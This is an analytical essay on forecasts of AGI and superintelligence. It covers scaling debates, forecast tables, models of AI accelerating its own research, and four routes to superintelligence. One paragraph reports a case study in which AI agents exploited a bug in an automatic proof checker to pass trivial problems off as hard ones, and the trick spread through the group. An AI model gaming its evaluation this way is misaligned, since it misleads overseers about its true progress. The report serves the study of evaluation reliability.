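The scaling maximalists' best argument is that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude, and that there is no principled reason to expect this to stop at any particular point. Amodei adds that models good at coding and research help build the next ones.

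Paradigm-shift advocates reply that even a smooth trend may not lead to general or superintelligent AI. Models still do poorly on problems unlike their training data, and developers may run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. In a stronger version of the argument, present systems lack the creativity to invent the architectures that would replace them, so people would have to make the breakthrough.

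Economic sceptics mostly doubt how soon AI will raise productivity, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, and regulation, liability and reorganisation could slow AI in the same way. Such a sceptic can have $s=0.9$ and expect AGI next year. The main objection is that AI can spread faster because it is software, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one.

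The label "scaling maximalist" fits some of its examples badly. *AI 2027* describes a leading model that learns continually and reasons in internal vectors, so it evidently forecasts large changes in method, and it forecasts that AI will find them. In the formula, someone with this view could have a low $s$ and still give AGI a high chance by 2029, because the chance of AGI in the second branch would be far above 5%.

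The groups also disagree less about dates than about methods. Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun as saying in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. The early part of his range overlaps with the maximalists' range.

Sarma and colleagues suggest testing who is right by watching what training runs costing $10 billion or more achieve, and whether the gains carry over to new kinds of problems. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record score should hardly change $s$. A test that can distinguish real generalisation from interpolation would be much more informative, but designing one is an unsolved problem.

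### What the current forecasts are forecasts of

The newest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The table lists this forecast with others. The last row is a survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss.

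| Who and when | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones |
| Amodei, January 2026 | One to two years | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | The "first general AI system" |
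| Karpathy, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel | About a decade | AGI |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer | Human-level AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 2047 | Machines better than people at every task |

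Some of the spread comes from the conditions attached to the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption gives only about a 40% chance overall. Multiplying panel medians is rough, but it shows the size of the effect. The year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

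The AI Futures Project's condition also makes its headline date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. OpenAI repeatedly paused work on its most capable models in 2026, so a slowdown is a real possibility. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, the overall chance is 42%. The milestone would then be likely by that date if there is no slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

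Definitions matter at least as much. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is the time deployment takes, and some is probably an effect of wording. Metaculus forecasters give dates four years apart for the site's two definitions of general AI. Sarma and colleagues think forecasts on such sites lean early because a question that can be settled has to be about something narrower than AGI.

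The definition of AGI can also change $s$. Sarma and colleagues describe a test that divides general intelligence into ten abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory. Present methods may well fall short if AGI must remember as a person does, but a model that rereads its own notes might be enough if AGI only has to do most economically valuable work. A forecaster who uses someone else's $s$ therefore has to use the same definition of AGI.

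A large disagreement remains after these corrections. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. Even if AGI by this definition came ten years after a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it would arrive in 2037, 13 years before the panel's median.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. Lifland told Filan that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. He made the last change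 in response to METR's estimate of how fast one company is progressing. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the news urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, although they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions. A forecast that can move by about a year in three months should have a wide interval.

Hassabis's remark that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" sounds more definite than it is. At the broadest base rate, 0.2 shifts a year, the chance of at least one in two and a half years is 39%, but the chance of at least two is

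$$1-e^{-0.5}(1+0.5)\approx 9\%$$

So the difference between "one" and "two" is a factor of four, before allowing for the chance that they are the wrong breakthroughs.

### Would AI find a new paradigm sooner?

The remaining disagreement depends largely on whether AI will speed up AI research. Companies' own figures suggest it already does. In surveys cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as productive with a model from September 2025 and 4 times as productive with one from April 2026. The first figure is a median among heavy users and the second a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also cites Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more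 code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a controlled trial by METR, experienced programmers using early-2025 tools took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. According to the AI Futures Project, a later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The direction is clear enough, but staff surveys probably overstate the size of the speed-up.

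Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. One can write the strength of the loop as a product:

$$L=r\times u\times k$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The factor $u$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $k$ is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Acceleration sustains itself if $L$ is greater than 1.

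They take $k$ to be about 6.5 and calculate that $u$ would have to be at least 15%. This corresponds to an $r$ of about 1, the value if algorithms and research inputs both grow about threefold a year. They roughly estimate that $u$ has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, so $L$ is about 0.6.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. Each improvement brings a further 0.6 of an improvement, which brings another 0.36, and so on. The sum is $1/(1-0.6)=2.5$, so progress in algorithms would eventually level off at about 2.5 times the pace that outside inputs alone could support.

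Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration tentative, and its result depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The estimates they list range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research inputs still growing threefold, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold for $u$ would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. They also think $u$ has been rising, so their result is weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2028.

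Fast progress doesn't show which side of the threshold a company is on either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar number, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. Progress can be fast while this number is below 1, for example because spending is growing, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is the best recent evidence from inside a company. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total between 1.3 and 3 times, and at 1.3, the same 80% share would mean AI alone had raised the pace to only about 1.24 times.

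The time and computing power that experiments need could slow the process. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An AI that writes the code for an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the experiment to finish. No one knows whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

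Even a large speed-up in research might bring few new paradigms. In recent tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem with a clear score, but they did badly at complex debugging. One study found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, while another found that models were weak in both research taste and execution. Such systems would probably improve the transformer before they replaced it.

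Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Present models may be good at recombining human ideas but poor at forming new ones. For example, a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the concepts.

This worry seems less serious for a successor to the transformer than for physics. The transformer reused an existing idea, attention, and most of its current rivals already appear in published papers. AI researchers could help a lot just by testing those rivals properly and moving the good ones up the ladder of evidence. But they would also be improving the transformer, so a rival would have to beat a transformer that was getting better faster than before.

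The simple base rate gave a 15% chance of a new leading architecture by mid-2029. If AI makes the search for new designs 1.7 times as fast, the chance rises to 25%. If only half of the extra speed carries over, it rises to 20%, which seems reasonable because researchers must still wait for experiments and the transformer keeps improving.

Someone more confident in AI researchers might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029, if a shift is needed, at 15% instead of 5%. The forecast would then rise from 14% to 22% for the forecaster with $s=0.2$ and from 36.5% to 39.5% for the one with $s=0.7$, so $s$ would matter less.

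### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all be under way at once.

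| Route | How it would work | Main frictions | What might overcome them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Bigger models, more data, more and faster copies | Good data runs out; money, chips and energy can't keep growing | Simulated and self-generated data; income from AI |
| Paradigm shift | A new architecture or way of training | Unknown in advance; research gets harder | AI that helps with the research |
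| Collectives | Many AGI systems work as an organisation or a market | Coordination costs; identical copies may add little | Specialisation; very fast communication |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves the next AI | Tests can't keep up; experiments take time | Automated tests |

Scaling might be enough to produce superintelligence even if no single model became cleverer than a person. Millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a human, would plausibly count as a superintelligence if they could work together. It is unclear whether they could. Human organisations gain a lot from having people who know different things, whereas today's groups of AI agents mostly gain from doing more things at once.

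Besides rewriting its own code, AI can improve recursively by producing proofs, software and worked solutions for the next model to learn from. Groups of agents can also divide their work more efficiently and use the resources they save to run more agents.

The usual objection to recursive improvement is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This is a good answer for the thinking part of research, but having more researchers doesn't make experiments run faster.

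The evaluation problem may be more serious. An AI that improves itself needs a reliable measure of improvement, and people can't easily grade work that is beyond them. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. If the experimenters had looked only at the scores, they would have wrongly concluded that the agents were making rapid progress in mathematics.

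Governments or companies could also deliberately slow all four routes after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries makes this less likely.

Forecasts from AGI onwards are weaker than forecasts of AGI, partly because only scaling has a historical record that a forecaster can fit a curve to, and no part of that record comes from systems above human level across the board. Feedback makes this worse. Suppose algorithmic efficiency $A$ starts at 1 and grows according to

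$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{E}$$

where $E$ measures how much faster improvements arrive as $A$ rises. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is $E=1$.

| $E$ | $A$ after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 35 | Infinite |

Shortages would stop real growth long before it became infinite. But after a year the highest and lowest values differ by only about 10%, while published estimates of the yearly rate range from threefold to tenfold, so nobody could tell from a year of data which row applies.

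This is why well-informed people can disagree widely about the time from AGI to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues write that some expect AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, while others expect limits on hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs in its August model, after accounting for the time developers need to train a new system before they benefit from better algorithms.

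### Claims about 2028 and 2029

The safest claim is that the computing for a fixed AI task will get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut its cost at least fourfold a year, even without growth in investment. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of 32 over two and a half years, so work that needs $1 million of computing now would need about $31,000 in mid-2029. This doesn't depend on $s$, and it would hold even if the best models stopped improving, as long as the efficiency gains continued. The total bill could still rise if people used much more AI or needed larger models to stay ahead of competitors.

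A forecaster can also give a probability that AI will take over most programming or research at a leading company by the end of 2028, since the milestone is fairly specific and she can extrapolate from existing measurements. She should say whether she assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Outsiders would need the company's data to check whether the milestone had been reached.

With the illustrative inputs, the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 ranged from 14% to about 40%, depending on $s$ and on how much AI helps to find a new paradigm. Near-certainty in either direction is hard to justify. Even someone who is 90% sure that present methods suffice, and 90% sure that, if they do, they will produce AGI by then, ends up at about 82%. A forecast below 5% requires confidence either that present methods are insufficient and no replacement will work in time, or that progress will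 be much slower than recent trends suggest.

The range for superintelligence by the end of 2029 is too wide to be of much use. If the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is between 10% and 30%, and the chance that superintelligence follows within a year is between 5% (for someone who expects lasting bottlenecks) and 50% (for someone who expects a rapid takeoff), the product is between 0.5% and 15%. That is enough to reject claims that superintelligence by the end of 2029 is impossible or that it is likely. A question about it might also be impossible to settle, since nobody has a test that compares a machine with ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts.
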